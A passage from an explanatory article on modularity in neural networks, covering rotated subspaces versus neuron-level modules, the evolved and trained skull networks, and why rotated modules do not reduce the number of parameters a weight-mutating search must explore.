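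They applied this to recurrent networks with 256 neurons that had learned 11 simple tasks. One task was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and another was to report which of two stimuli was stronger. They also looked for separate representations of content and artistic style in an image model, and of grammar and meaning in a language model.

| Network and measure | Neurons | Rotation | Any linear map |
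|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, softplus units (index) | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Recurrent, tanh units (index) | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Image model, style (ratio) | 1.1 | 7.2 | 16.1 |
| Image model, content (ratio) | 1.0 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| Language model, grammar (advantage) | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Language model, meaning (advantage) | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

The first two rows differ only in how a neuron turns its total input into an output. Softplus is a smoothed version of ReLU, while tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. With tanh, removing neurons didn't separate the tasks at all, and even an optimised choice of neurons reached an index of only 0.08. A rotation, however, separated them fairly well. So changing the type of unit can prevent any method that looks for groups of neurons from finding the modules.

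The method succeeded only when the tasks had nothing in common. For pairs that shared a computation, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them, the highest index under any setting was 0.05. This fits the first premise of the 2022 hypothesis, since the networks were modular only where the computation factorises. It also helps to answer the objection that a flexible enough map could separate anything. In a further test on recurrent networks that judged either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, the fitted maps had an average index of 0.26, compared with 0.01 for maps fitted to shuffled answers and less than 0.001 for random maps with the same amount of stretching.

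The image and language results are less conclusive because Saha and colleagues didn't remove anything from the network. They measured whether, for example, images with the same style lie close together in the style directions. The ratio in the table is how many times more often the nearest images match in the intended directions than in the other ones, so 1 means no separation. In the last two rows, which give an advantage instead of a ratio, 0 means no separation. These results show that the information is separable, but the network may not use it separately. In their experiment on motion and colour, for example, one direction predicted the strength of the motion well and another the strength of the colour, yet removing either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Only removing a space of about 15 dimensions had the expected effect.

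### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest reason to doubt that ordinary training finds a computation's natural parts. It compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so the picture shows all of the network's behaviour. Any neuron's output can also be drawn as a picture.

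The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents of the next generation. An evolutionary algorithm changed the networks that generated the pictures, adding neurons and connections over time. The second network had the same layers as the first but started from random weights, and gradient descent trained it to copy the skull.

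The two networks produce practically identical pictures but differ internally. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing one weight may widen the mouth without changing the rest of the picture. In the trained network, the two sides don't become symmetrical until the output, after 12 layers of what looks like patchwork, and changing any weight distorts the picture in a meaningless way.

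Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured, entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes the same thing in several disconnected places, and entangled because things that ought to be independent affect one another. By this definition, the network trained to draw the skull is both, while the two adders that Csordás and colleagues found are fractured but hardly entangled, since removing one left the other nearly intact.

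Kumar and colleagues think it unlikely that the trained network, like the networks with tanh units, is modular and only needs a rotation to show it. The patchwork contains fine patterns that don't resemble a skull, and a change of coordinates didn't make the features look more orderly. They also moved the weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. The evolved skull still varied in meaningful ways, while the trained one still lost its structure.

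The comparison is limited to a handful of pictures, and the two networks differ in much more than whether evolution or gradient descent produced them. People guided the evolution, the evolved network grew from a small one, and nobody was trying to produce a skull from the start. The evolved network's ancestors had to satisfy one visitor's taste after another, which resembles the changing goals that are supposed to favour modularity. Kumar and colleagues say that a fixed objective may be a bigger cause of fractured representations than gradient descent, and that evolution with a fixed objective would probably produce them too.

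They suspect that the problem also affects large language models, but the evidence for this is thin. In one example, GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added up three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but in all three trials gave ten as the total for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but as the skull example shows, correct answers are weak evidence of whether a network uses one counting mechanism or several.

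Shai and colleagues present their transformers as a reason for optimism on this point. The difference between the tasks may explain much of the disagreement. The five processes produced a huge number of different sequences, so a network that treated every combination as a separate case would have had far too much to learn. The skull is one fixed picture, and a network can reproduce each half separately without error. The two studies also addressed different questions. Three of the five processes in the transformer experiment were of the same kind, and separate directions for their states don't reveal whether the network updates them with one mechanism or three, so a factored representation could still be fractured in Kumar and colleagues' sense.

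### Separate subspaces and shared weights

A network's wiring can be divided into modules when its function isn't, and vice versa. The two-module networks described at the beginning had divided wiring but often an undivided function. In the later experiments by Béna and Goodman, the modules didn't specialise when the two digits were strongly correlated, because recognising one digit already provided most of the information needed to recognise the other. Specialisation also changed over time within a single run, as information passed between the modules. The tanh networks, and perhaps the transformers, had a divided function but no division among the neurons.

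For the 2022 hypothesis it matters a good deal which of the two a network has. Consider a layer that carries two independent signals and has to multiply the first by 2 and the second by 5. If each signal has its own neuron, the weights are

| | From neuron 1 | From neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To neuron 1 | 2 | 0 |
| To neuron 2 | 0 | 5 |

If the network stores the same signals at 45 degrees to the neurons, before and after the layer, the weights that do the same job are

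| | From neuron 1 | From neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To neuron 1 | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| To neuron 2 | −1.5 | 3.5 |

Both layers are perfectly modular at the orthogonal level, but only the first has modular weights. If a mutation adds 1 to the top-left weight of the first layer, the factor for the first signal rises from 2 to 3 and nothing else changes. The same mutation in the second layer changes the factors to 2.5 and 5.5, and each signal leaks into the other with strength 0.5. Raising only the first factor from 2 to 3 in that layer would require changing all four weights by 0.5 at once.

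Under the hypothesis, modularity makes search easier by dividing the parameters among modules. A layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has 10,000 weights. If ten modules share the layer equally and each has its own neurons, only 1,000 weights are in use, 100 per module. If the modules instead occupy rotated subspaces that don't line up with individual neurons, nearly all 10,000 weights are in use and nearly every one affects all ten modules. Separate subspaces therefore don't reduce the number of parameters to search, and for a search that mutates single weights, the third premise fails as badly as it does under universal pleiotropy.

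Rotation is less of a problem for gradient descent. Plain gradient descent takes equivalent steps however the coordinates are rotated, so it can improve one rotated signal without disturbing the other by changing all four weights together. Adam doesn't have this property exactly, because it adjusts the step size for each weight separately. This property may be why trained networks often have separate subspaces without separate neurons. Gradient descent is unlikely to favour one rotation over another unless something else in the network singles out individual neurons, such as the shape of their activation function, a penalty on weights or noise that grows with activity.
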